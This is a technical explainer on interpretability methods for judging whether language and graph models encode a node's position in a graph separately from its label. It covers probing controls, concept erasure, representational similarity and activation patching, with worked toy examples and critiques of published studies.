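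Restricting the probe to a single direction doesn't stop it from reading the label when there are few labels. If 15 labels have linearly independent vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions, then for any 15 values we choose, some direction will assign those values to the labels. Selectivity is more informative with thousands of labels, so with 15 it is better to shuffle the labels and hold out combinations.

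*Conditional probing* (2021) offers another approach, which measures what the hidden state *h* adds to a known baseline. With the label L as the baseline and depth D as the target, the gain is

H(D | L) − H(D | L, *h*)

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits, for the chosen type of probe. In practice, one probe receives the label and a vector of zeros, and another receives the label and the hidden state. In the 80/20 mixture, the label leaves about 0.69 of the original 1.64 bits, so a perfect depth encoding would add 0.69 bits. A hidden state that contained only the label would add nothing. Like the other controls, this can't tell depth from some other structural cue, such as the number of edges.

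### Probing for proofs

The same problem arises when the graph is a proof written in ordinary language. The nodes are statements, the edges show which statements support which, and each statement's wording serves as its label.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, made an early attempt using attention weights instead of hidden states. Their probe first identified which parts of the input the answer depended on and then predicted each part's height in the reasoning tree. It was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking at the most similar training cases. They rescaled its score F against the score from an untrained model:

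(F_model − F_untrained) / (1 − F_untrained)

One task was to find the *k*-th smallest of 16 numbers, for *k* from 1 to 8. After GPT-2 was fine-tuned on this task, the rescaled scores were 77% to 94% for finding the relevant numbers and 88% to 98% for their heights. Before fine-tuning, neither score exceeded 26%.

The untrained baseline doesn't rule out a cue from the size of the numbers. A small number is likely to be among the smallest in any list, so a model that learned to attend to small numbers would raise the scores without comparing the numbers in the list. Hou and colleagues also probed LLaMA, an early Meta model, on the logic dataset ProofWriter, but they kept only proofs of at most one step, which provide little evidence about depth.

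Zhong and colleagues studied longer proofs. Their method, Reasoning DAG Probing, treats each proof as a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, meaning that its edges have directions and never form a loop. One of their ProofWriter examples asks whether Fiona is nice:

```
cold > green > young > smart > red > nice
also: green > smart, green > nice
```

The problem states that Fiona is cold, and rules such as "green people are young" give the rest. Depth here counts towards the conclusion instead of away from a root. If r(u, v) is the length of the longest directed path from u to v, and s is the final conclusion, then

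depth(v) = max_u r(u, s) − r(v, s)

"Fiona is cold" has depth 0 and "Fiona is nice" has depth 5. The distance between two statements is the length of the longest directed path between them, in either direction, and is undefined if there is no path. "Green" and "nice" are therefore at distance 4 even though they are adjacent.

To get a hidden state for each statement, Zhong and colleagues gave the model all the facts and rules, followed by that statement, and averaged the hidden states over the statement's tokens. Each probe learned a single direction **w**. The depth probe scored a statement as **w**ᵀ**z**, where **z** is its averaged hidden state, and its loss for two statements u and v with u one level deeper was

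log(1 + exp(−(**w**ᵀ**z**_u − **w**ᵀ**z**_v)))

This loss is small when the probe ranks u well above v. The distance and adjacency probes used **w**ᵀ|**z**_u − **z**_v|, where the bars mean the absolute value of each entry. The distance probe was trained on squared error and the adjacency probe on yes-or-no answers.

They ran these probes on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and on others including Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-3.2-3B. Besides ProofWriter, they used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and TACO, a set of programming problems. In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, all three properties were easiest to read in a broad band of middle layers, especially around layer 22. Shallow statements were easiest to read in earlier layers and deep ones in later layers. Results improved with the size of the Qwen3 model up to about 8 billion parameters, while differences in later training mattered much less.

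The three probes provide less independent evidence than they seem to. Joining the longest path from statement u to statement v with the longest path from v to the conclusion gives a path from u to the conclusion, so the distance between two statements can't exceed the difference in their depths. In the Fiona proof, the distance equals the difference in depth for every pair. Depth also predicts adjacency well. In the ProofWriter test set, 5,425 of the 6,026 pairs one level apart were adjacent, compared with 1,173 of the 11,878 pairs two to five levels apart. Calling two statements adjacent if and only if they are one level apart would be right for 90% of these pairs.

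### Cues in the wording of each statement

Zhong and colleagues compared their probes with three baselines: the statement without the facts and rules, word counts instead of hidden states, and shuffled targets. The full method clearly beat all three on ProofWriter. With shuffled targets, the correlations for depth and distance were near zero at every layer. With the statement alone, scores were low and hardly changed from layer to layer.

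These baselines show that a statement's wording alone can't explain the whole result, but they don't rule out simple cues that combine the wording with the rest of the problem. The clearest such cue is whether a statement repeats a given fact. "Fiona is cold" appears word for word among the given facts, while the other five statements in the proof don't. A probe that detected only this repetition would have a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with depth on the Fiona proof. None of the three baselines would reveal the cue, because removing the facts removes the repetition, word counts don't record which sentences were repeated, and shuffling the targets breaks every association at once.

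These inputs also left out the question, so the model had no way to identify the conclusion that depth is counted towards. The probe may instead have decoded how many steps each statement takes to derive from the facts. The two counts are the same in the Fiona proof. They differ when a given fact enters only at the last step, since that fact has a high depth but takes no steps to derive. Scoring the probe separately on such facts would show which count it decodes, and leaving out all the given facts would remove the repetition cue.

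Zhong and colleagues do not report results for an untrained model or for a control that assigns each statement a fixed random depth. Where statements recur across problems, it would be easy to add the random-depth control and to hold out combinations of statement and depth. For example, "Fiona is green" could be a given fact in one problem and the third step of a proof in another.

Wording matters more in the other two datasets. Probe scores were generally higher on GSM8K than on ProofWriter, but the statement-only and word-count baselines were also slightly stronger. In TACO, the nodes are steps of a program and the final output is always the deepest node, so a probe could learn to associate printing a result with high depth.

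Correct answers tended to have slightly higher probe scores than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlapped a lot. In a separate experiment, Zhong and colleagues used the probes to reconstruct the proof graph while versions of Qwen3-4B wrote their reasoning. Reconstruction quality tended to rise before accuracy did, most clearly on ProofWriter.

They then used the probes to steer the model. At chosen points in the reasoning, they found the latest mention of each proof statement and changed its hidden state at layer 21 with one gradient step, limited in size, to reduce the three probes' errors relative to the correct graph. The model reprocessed the text from there and continued writing.

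This intervention goes beyond reading the hidden states, but it can't show by itself that the model normally uses depth. The correct graph determines the direction of the change, so the intervention may give the model information about the solution. A corrected answer would be better evidence if equally large changes towards a wrong graph, which places the same statements at different depths, didn't also correct the answer.

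## Separating label and position information in the hidden states

A probe can recover a node's depth from a hidden state that also contains its label, but the probe's score doesn't show how the model stores the two. For the encoding to be structural, the model must represent depth the same way for every label. Researchers can check this by splitting up the variance of the hidden states, comparing the distances between them, or erasing the label and probing again. All three methods can mislead, as a very small example can show.

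Suppose that hidden states had only two entries, and that each node had one of two labels and one of two depths. Averaging over many prompts gives these hidden states:

| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Label A | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Label B | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |

The first entry depends only on the label and the second only on the depth. A linear probe can read depth perfectly from the sign of the second entry, whatever the node's label, so this is structural encoding.

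### Splitting the variance

The tester first averages the hidden states for each combination of label and depth, always at the same layer. If h(a, d) is the average for label a at depth d, then

h(a, d) = μ + α_a + δ_d + γ_(a,d)

Here μ is the overall mean, α_a is label a's mean minus μ, and δ_d is depth d's mean minus μ. The interaction γ is whatever remains. If all combinations of label and depth have equal weight, the average squared lengths of α, δ and γ add up to the total variance, so each can be expressed as a percentage of it.

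In the example, μ is (0, 0), the label part is (±3, 0), the depth part is (0, ±1), and there is no interaction. The squared lengths are 9 and 1, so label accounts for 90% of the variance and depth for 10%. A probe can still read depth perfectly, so depth's small share of the variance doesn't show that the model mostly ignores it. Multiplying the second entry by ten would raise depth's share to 92% without changing the probe's accuracy.

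The interaction share is more informative than the label and depth shares. Suppose we flip the sign of the second entry for label B, so that its states are (−3, −1) at depth 1 and (−3, 1) at depth 2. Label still accounts for 90% of the variance, but depth now accounts for none and the interaction for 10%. The hidden state still determines the depth, but reading the depth from the second entry requires knowing the label. This is no longer structural encoding, and a linear probe for depth can get at most three of the four cases right.

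Noise alone produces a large interaction between label and depth. With 15 labels and four depths, there are 60 averages. If these were pure noise, the expected shares of variance would be 24% for label, 5% for depth and 71% for the interaction, because the three parts have 14, 3 and 42 degrees of freedom. The tester should therefore shuffle the label-depth pairs among the hidden states and repeat the calculation to see how much variance each part explains by chance.

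A token's place in the prompt also adds variance to the hidden states. Song and Zhong (2023) used the same kind of split for ordinary text in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* and found a distinct component for place in the sequence, which often forms a spiral. If the prompt lists a tree's edges from the root down, that component could be mistaken for depth in the tree.

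An interaction between label and graph position in the last layers may simply reflect the model's next-token prediction, which depends on both in a path task. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar apparent interaction between the task in the prompt and the current token. Nearly all of it disappeared when the regression also included the model's output scores for the next token. The study found that task information was cleanest in the middle layers.

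### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares two sets of distances. The tester measures the distance between every pair of averaged hidden states, then calculates what those distances would look like if only the label mattered, or only the graph, and correlates each prediction with the measurements. The four states in the example form six pairs, two of each kind:

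| Pair | Distance | Squared distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label, different depth | 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Same depth, different label | 6 | 36 | −0.8 |
| Both different | 6.3 | 40 | −1 |

If we predict a distance of 0 for pairs with the same label and 1 for all other pairs, the correlation with the measured distances is almost 1. Predicting distance from depth in the same way gives a correlation of −0.44, as if the model stored depth backwards. The correlation is negative because two different states with the same depth must have different labels, and a difference in label adds far more distance than a difference in depth.

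The tester can solve this by fitting both predictions at once. In the example, a difference in labels adds 36 to the squared distance, and a difference in depths adds 4. The tester can also use only pairs with different labels. These are 6 apart when the depths match and 6.3 apart when they don't, so their distance correlates perfectly with whether the depths differ.

Cosine similarity can also miss information that the hidden states contain. States with the same label have a similarity of 0.8 and states with the same depth have a similarity of −0.8, even though depth can be read perfectly from the states. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) compares hidden states from two-step questions that share a middle entity and finds that they become more similar during training. This is good evidence that the model represents the entity consistently, but those states could still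 contain a lot of other information.

Cosine similarity also depends on where the origin is. Adding (10, 10) to all four states changes none of the distances between them, but it raises the cosine similarity of the two depth-1 states from −0.8 to 0.95. Hidden states often have a large shared component like this, so it is best to subtract the overall mean before computing cosine similarity.

### Erasing the label and probing again

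Erasure removes the label information from the hidden states and then checks whether a new probe can still read the position. Iterative nullspace projection does this in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label.
2. Project the hidden states so that they no longer vary along the directions the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until it does no better than chance.

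LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs only one step. It makes the smallest average change to the hidden states that leaves every label with the same mean. If Σ is the covariance of the hidden states and C their covariance with the labels, the result is

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where Q projects onto the space spanned by the columns of Σ^(−1/2)C. Once the means are equal, no linear classifier can get a lower loss than one that ignores the hidden state. For k labels, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions.

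In the example, both methods set the first entry to zero. For each label, the states become (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the label is gone but depth is still perfectly readable. This is much better evidence of structural encoding than the 10% share of variance or the cosine similarities.

Nullspace projection and LEACE can give different results when the directions for label and depth overlap, as some features do in a model of Manhattan's streets discussed in a later section. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of ±(3, 0) for the label and ±(0.8, 0.6) for depth. The first round of nullspace projection leaves some label information, so a second round is needed, and this removes the only remaining dimension and all depth information with it. LEACE removes the ±(3, 0) term and leaves the depth term intact. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, many rounds of projection could still remove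 position information along with the label.

Neither method can separate label from depth if the two are correlated in the data. Suppose label A is at depth 1 in 90% of cases and label B is at depth 2 in 90%. The mean hidden state is then (3, 0.8) for A and (−3, −0.8) for B. LEACE makes these means equal, which shrinks the second entry from ±1 to ±0.2 for the common combinations. If that entry also had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the accuracy of a probe that read its sign would fall from 98% to 69%. If A were always at depth 1 and B always at depth 2, LEACE would remove all the depth information. The tester should therefore fit the erasure on graphs with shuffled labels.

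With nonlinear codes, a probe trained after erasure can miss depth information that the model stores, or seem to find it while actually reading the label. In the version of the example with flipped signs, a small neural network can read depth perfectly before erasure. Afterwards only the second entry is left, and its sign means opposite things for the two labels, so no probe can recover depth. A failure after erasure may therefore mean that the model stores depth in a form tied to the label. LEACE blocks only linear classifiers, so if the second probe is a neural network, it may recover the label and use it to predict depth. The tester should therefore check that the same type of probe can no longer predict the label.

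### Familiar words that rearrange into a graph

The best-known evidence that graph position can change hidden states comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*. They used the random-walk task that Kowalyshyn and colleagues later used, with unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" placed at random on a 4×4 grid. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for each word over the last 50 tokens, then plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which they vary most. With enough context, the plot at layer 26 looks like the grid. When the words formed a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

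They also tried words that already have an order, placing the seven days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The first two principal components still showed the ordinary order of the week. The new ring appeared only in the third and fourth, yet with enough context the model's predictions followed it. So the problem in the four-vector example also occurs in a real model, where a researcher who looked only at the highest-variance directions would have missed the graph the model was following.

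To measure the rearrangement, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the hidden states of adjacent words:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where A_ij is 1 if words i and j are adjacent and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy started to climb quickly. They concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict valid steps. They also considered whether the model simply copies neighbours it has seen, and rejected this because accuracy didn't rise the way it would if a model could recall a word's neighbours perfectly after seeing the word once or twice. But that only rules out perfect copying. A model that copied more reliably as examples accumulated could still fit the data.

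### The same picture from averaging neighbours

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation. Some attention heads copy information from the previous token into the current one. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so averaging a word's hidden states over many visits gives the word plus an average of its neighbours:

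ẽ_i = e_i + (1/|N(i)|) Σ_(j in N(i)) e_j

Arditi started with 16 random vectors, which showed no pattern when plotted. After one round of this averaging, the plot showed a clear 4×4 grid.

A ring shows why this works. Each word starts with a random vector of length 1. In thousands of dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so we can treat the dot product of any two as zero. After averaging, each word's vector is its original vector plus half of each neighbour's, so its squared length is 1.5.

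| Distance on the ring | What the two vectors share | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each contains half of the other's vector | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Half of the word between them | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 3 or more | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

With 16 words, the distances between these vectors correlate at 0.68 with distance on the ring. A similarity analysis would therefore suggest a map of the whole ring, although each vector contains only a word and its two neighbours. To guard against this, the tester can use the same averaging on random vectors as a baseline, or look only at pairs at least three edges apart.

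Even a correlation among distant pairs wouldn't rule out averaging, because a model can repeat the averaging in every layer. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, prove that repeated averaging produces this kind of geometry in a simplified transformer. They take the attention patterns as given, and report that their assumptions account for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models. Repeated averaging combines information from across the graph, so the hidden states do contain information about the graph, but whether the model uses it is disputed.

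Arditi tested this by switching off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 85% | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40% | Still clear |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% | Disrupted |

The third row is the most informative because the grid survived while accuracy fell by more than half, so the geometry alone is not enough for the model to do the task well. But the averaging explanation is incomplete. Arditi acknowledges that previous-token heads are active from the start, yet the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Averaging over more visits in a longer context doesn't explain this delay, because the plots always use a window of fixed length.

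### Whether the model uses the arrangement

Park and colleagues made a first attempt to find out by changing the last word's hidden state along two principal components so that it matched another word's position in the plot. On the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Using three components raised the rate to 68%.

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed a three-dimensional subspace that contained most of the grid geometry. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Removing the grid subspace lowered accuracy further when the top previous-token heads were already turned off. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how those heads help.

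Neither experiment fully separates position from label. If the picture comes from averaging neighbours, its axes are made of word vectors. The left-right axis, for example, would be roughly the words on the left minus the words on the right. Moving a hidden state along this axis would also make it more like particular words, and removing the axis would make words harder to tell apart, which would hurt copying too. A random subspace is too weak a control because it contains almost none of this label information. A better control would remove axes built from the same words after shuffling their places on the grid.

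Ransome also found that the grid appeared in nearly the same subspace every time the same words kept the same places, but that the subspaces were barely aligned when the words moved to new places. If the model encoded position with fixed directions for "left" and "top", the subspace should not have changed. Neighbour averaging predicts the change, because the axes depend on which words are next to each other. The hidden states therefore contain graph position, but apparently in a form that depends on the labels.

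Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that averaging alone can't explain their results. In their mixed walks, when the grid and the ring used the same 16 words, both graphs appeared in the hidden states, in orthogonal subspaces. They say copying would have produced a single blend. But principal components are always orthogonal, and averaging over both sets of neighbours could plausibly leave each graph visible in different components. Their numerical measure also gives the argument little support. For the ring, normalised Dirichlet energy rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with a long one, although a lower value is supposed to mean a closer match to the graph.

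Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether models can use the arrangement for anything else. They studied three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, and tracked how well distances between hidden states correlated with distances on the grid, a form of representational similarity analysis. The models reliably predicted valid next words when they continued the walk directly, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and the answer came a few tokens later. The hidden states matched the graph equally well in both cases. This fits the copying explanation, since the current word was no longer the last token.

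In a second task, the prompt gave examples of a rule such as "move two places down the grid", and the models had to apply it to a new word. Accuracy was about 40% on a 4×4 grid and generally poor elsewhere. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so those models could learn the rule itself. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the arrangement is largely inert, meaning readable but not used by the model. Part of the problem may be that the arrangement didn't carry over from the walk to the examples, since the same words matched the grid less closely there.

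### Hiding a node's features in a very large graph model

A similar question arises for models that receive a graph directly instead of as text. In *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models*, Bechler-Speicher, Gottlieb and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer on a graph from Meta with about 50 billion nodes and edges. To test whether it relied on "node identity shortcuts" or on the graph around each node, they computed node embeddings once with the real node features and once with a mask token in their place. The average cosine similarity between the two versions ranged from 0.31 to 0.76 across tasks and node types. They took this as confirmation that the model uses the surrounding graph to reconstruct the missing information.

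A cosine similarity of about 0.3 between hidden states before and after masking the label can come from a model that encodes graph position perfectly or from one that doesn't encode it at all. In the four-vector example, which encodes position perfectly, masking the label would turn (3, 1) into (0, 1), and the similarity between these is 0.32. A model that ignores the graph and has 1 as the second entry for every node would give the same result. If anything, a low similarity shows that the label matters a lot, since a model that ignored it would score 1.

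Node features also differ from arbitrary labels because they can contain real information about a node, so relying on them isn't necessarily a shortcut. The paper has somewhat better evidence that the model adds something to these features. On one task, a small network trained on the raw features scored 63.66 out of 100 on a measure of precision and recall, while one trained on the large model's embeddings scored 95.19. But the embeddings also benefit from pretraining, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of the graph either.

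A direct test would keep the features masked and rewire the edges around a node. If the node's embedding stayed the same, the model could not be using those edges. If it changed, the next step would be to check whether a probe on embeddings computed with masked features can predict a node's position in graphs the probe wasn't trained on, and to measure how much accuracy the model loses on its tasks when the features are masked.

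## Swapping hidden states to see what the model uses

Even if a hidden state contains a node's depth in a form that doesn't depend on the label, the model may not use it to answer. Probes can't show whether it does, because they only read the hidden states. To find out, researchers have to change a hidden state while the model runs and see how that affects the answer. They can either remove a property from the state or replace the state with one from another prompt.

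### Readable but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one model on a sample of ordinary sentence pairs and another on a set of the same size in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then probed both models for tense on other sentences. For one type of network, the probe scored 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after past-tense training. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors. When the vectors started out random, the scores fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

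They also built a toy task in which the model had to determine whether two strings begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, somewhere after the first letter. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Models with smaller hidden states kept less information about it. Similarly, a probe might be able to read depth from a model trained only to predict whether two nodes share an edge.

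### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether a model uses a property by erasing it from the hidden states and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. They tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google, using the iterative nullspace projection described in the previous section. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly in a setting where it could see the word itself.

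| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer, but BERT did no worse when this information was removed. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT's performance. Six properties is a small sample, but the phrase result alone shows that a probe can read a property at a point in the network where the model doesn't use it.

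The last column is an essential control, because removing any large part of a hidden state does damage. It is barely informative in the first row, because erasing grammatical relations took 738 directions and BERT's hidden states have only 768 entries. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and needed 779 projections. Random directions then did more harm than the chosen ones, because 779 random directions cover the whole space and leave nothing. With LEACE, the one-step erasure method, they removed only 41 directions, and accuracy fell to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for 41 random directions. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but far less than the original fall to 7.1% suggests.

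As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct value of the property back to the model and retrained the later layers. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the earlier drop. The same two controls would work for depth in a graph model. But removing depth can only show that the model does worse without it. Replacing one depth with another is a stricter test, because it should produce a particular new answer.

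### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on a donor prompt and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on a receiver prompt and record the output.
3. Run the receiver prompt again, put in the donor's state at one layer and one token, and let the later layers finish.

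They score the effect by the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token. Let LD be the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the receiver's answer. The effect is then

(LD_patched − LD_receiver) / (LD_donor − LD_receiver)

A score of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means the model now favours the donor's answer as strongly as it did in the donor run. If LD is −4 for the receiver, 4 for the donor and 2 after the swap, the score is 0.75.

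Logits are a better basis than probabilities because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). But Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model. In the example, a patch that made the two answers equally likely would give LD = 0 and a score of 0.5. It therefore helps to look at the two logits separately and to count how often the answer changes.

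Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. If the queried label is the same in the donor and receiver but its depth differs, the label can't cause an effect. The donor should also be a real prompt. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its input vectors, but Zhang and Nanda found that noise can disrupt the model's normal attention patterns. When they traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the largest effect was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words.

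### A paired swap for depth

Suppose a model reads a 15-node tree followed by two node labels, and answers "first" or "second" depending on which node is deeper. Because the answer isn't a label, patching a hidden state can't change it just by changing which label the model writes. The model was trained on the earlier mixture, in which 80% of trees have their nodes numbered level by level, so labels 2 and 3 are usually at depth 1, label 5 at depth 2 and label 12 at depth 3.

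The receiver prompt contains a tree with shuffled labels, where nodes 3 and 12 are at depth 1, node 5 is at depth 2 and node 2 is at depth 3. The question compares 3 with 5, so the right answer is "second". The tester replaces the hidden state of the 3 in the question, which comes after all the edges, with the hidden state from the same place in another prompt.

| State put in place of node 3 | Label lookup | Label matching | Structural encoding |
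|---|---|---|---|
| Label 3, from a tree where it is at depth 3 | second | second | **first** |
| Label 12, from a tree where it is at depth 1 | **first** | second | second |
| Label 2, from a tree where it is at depth 1 | second | **first** | second |

Each swap changes the answer under just one mechanism. The first keeps the label and changes the depth, so only a model that reads depth from the state changes its answer. The other two keep the depth and change the label. With label lookup, the model treats 12 as deep because nodes labeled 12 usually are. With label matching, the model takes the label from the patched state and finds it among the receiver's own edges, where 12 is shallow and 2 is deep.

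The result can change from layer to layer, so the tester should repeat all three swaps at every layer. For example, a model might start with only the label at the question token, climb to the root by matching labels, and then store the number of steps. Swaps at early layers would then fit the label-matching column, and those at later layers would fit the structural column.

The first node in the question should also be patched, because the state at that token can't contain the answer when the model hasn't yet read the second node. Half of the receivers should have "first" as the right answer, with the depths in the swaps reversed, so that a general preference for "first" doesn't look like an effect.

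Three controls help to interpret the results:

- **Same label and depth, different tree.** This should leave the answer alone. If it changes 10% of answers, that is the baseline for the other swaps.
- **Random direction.** The tester moves the state as far as the real swap did, but in a random direction. This shows whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. Like the random subspace in the grid experiment, it is easy to pass.
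- **Untrained model.** Its answers shouldn't follow the donor's depth. This catches mistakes in the scoring and effects of the architecture alone.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used the same principle to study how language models keep track of who loves what. In the receiver, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the donor, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the last token's state from the donor to the receiver. The model should answer "jam" if that state encodes "second in the list", "ale" if it encodes "Ann", and "pie" if it encodes a pointer to the donor's answer.

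All nine models in the study, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters, mixed the three mechanisms. With 20 pairs in the prompt, a pair's place in the list almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last pairs, but accounted for only about 20% of answers for pairs in the middle. A graph model may similarly fit one column of the table for some nodes and another column for others, so an average over all nodes could hide the difference.

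### Following a shuffled cycle

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) combines probes and patching on a graph task. The prompt lists the edges of a directed cycle of 16 nodes in shuffled order, then gives a start node and a number of hops from 1 to 15. The model must name the node where the walk ends. Each prompt has a new random cycle, so memorized links between labels don't help.

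The experiment compared two kinds of transformer. The looped model runs a block of four layers eight times. The untied model has 32 different layers, so it does as much computation with eight times as many parameters. Both models were trained only on the final output, with no supervision on the intermediate nodes. A training run counted as a success if accuracy reached 80% at every number of hops.

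| Learning rate | Looped | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The untied model can therefore solve the task, but over a narrower range of learning rates. At the highest rate, it succeeded in two of five runs when Sesodia and colleagues also trained layers 8, 16 and 24 to predict the output. Neither model did well on 32-node cycles. The looped model mastered the first six hops in one run, one hop in another and none in the third, while the untied model never got past one hop.

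They next trained a linear probe for each layer and hop. Each probe used the hidden state just before the answer to predict which node the walk had reached at that hop. They measured selectivity against probes trained on shuffled targets. Shuffling is a strong enough control here because the cycle is new in every prompt and the start label doesn't reveal the later nodes. The table gives the first layer at which selectivity reached 0.5 on four-hop questions, for one run of each model.

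| Model and learning rate | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 0.001 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Untied, 0.001 (fails the task) | 27 | Never | Never | Never |
| Untied, 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, 0.001, with extra training of middle layers | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

The looped model moves along the cycle gradually, while the untied model at the lower rate shows nothing beyond the start node until its last few layers. The number of hops per loop depends on how many loops the model has. A model with a two-layer block and 16 loops took about one hop per loop in two of three runs, while a model with an eight-layer block and four loops covered eight hops in those four loops.

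On a cycle of 16 nodes, 12 hops forwards lead to the same node as four hops backwards. Probes on the model with 16 loops showed that it goes forwards anyway. Peak selectivity was between 0.92 and 0.96 for each of the 12 nodes on the forward route, and at most 0.29 for the three nodes it would pass going backwards.

Another run of that model answered 95.9% of four-hop questions correctly, but the probes could hardly read its middle nodes. Peak selectivity was 0.80, 0.33 and 0.30 for the first three hops and 0.84 for the answer. In a more typical run, all four figures were at least 0.95. A model can evidently solve the task without storing every intermediate node in a form a linear probe can read.

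Sesodia and colleagues stopped the loop early and applied the model's output layer, a method called the logit lens, to see what the model itself would do with each state. In one run, after each loop from the fourth to the seventh, the model output the node reached after that many hops, and the probability rose from 0.53 to 1.00. Nodes the walk had already passed never got a probability above 0.10, so they no longer affected the output, although probes could still read them for about two more loops.

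### What the two patching experiments show

In the first patching experiment, the donor had the same cycle as the receiver but a different start node. After a chosen loop, Sesodia and colleagues replaced the receiver's states at the token just before the answer and at the answer's first digit with the donor's, then ran the remaining loops. If the model relies on those states, it should give the donor's answer. In the second experiment, the donor had the same start node but a different cycle. If the states encoded only the current node, the model should continue from that node along the receiver's edges. For example, after two hops on the donor's cycle and four on the receiver's, it would reach a node that was neither prompt's answer.

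The table covers the model with eight loops on six-hop questions, with 400 pairs of prompts and five questions in each.

| Training run | Same cycle: donor's answer | Different cycles: node that combines both walks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% only after loop 6 or later | Up to 19% |
| 2 and 3 | 100% after loop 2 or later | At most 6% |
| 4 | 97% after loop 2, at least 99.8% later | At most 6% |
| 5 | 46% to 70% | At most 6% |

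Guessing would give the combined node about 6% of the time, and an untrained model gave neither kind of answer. Without patching, run 5 answered only 76% of these questions correctly. The model with 16 loops did not produce the combined node more often than chance in any run.

The first experiment is strong evidence that the replaced states matter. In runs 2 and 3, a swap after loop 2 changed every answer, when the walk had barely begun. The later loops must therefore have finished the donor's walk, even though the question still named the receiver's start node. Run 1 is less informative, because the donor's state may already have contained the answer by loop 6.

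But this experiment doesn't show what the states carry. The donor's answer would also appear if they held only the donor's start node and the model did the whole walk later. The second experiment mostly failed to confirm that the model carries the current node's label and uses it to look up the next edge. Perhaps the state instead points to a position in the edge list, which would lead to the wrong edge in a prompt with a different cycle. If so, the model would not be using the label to choose the next hop, even though probes can read that label well.

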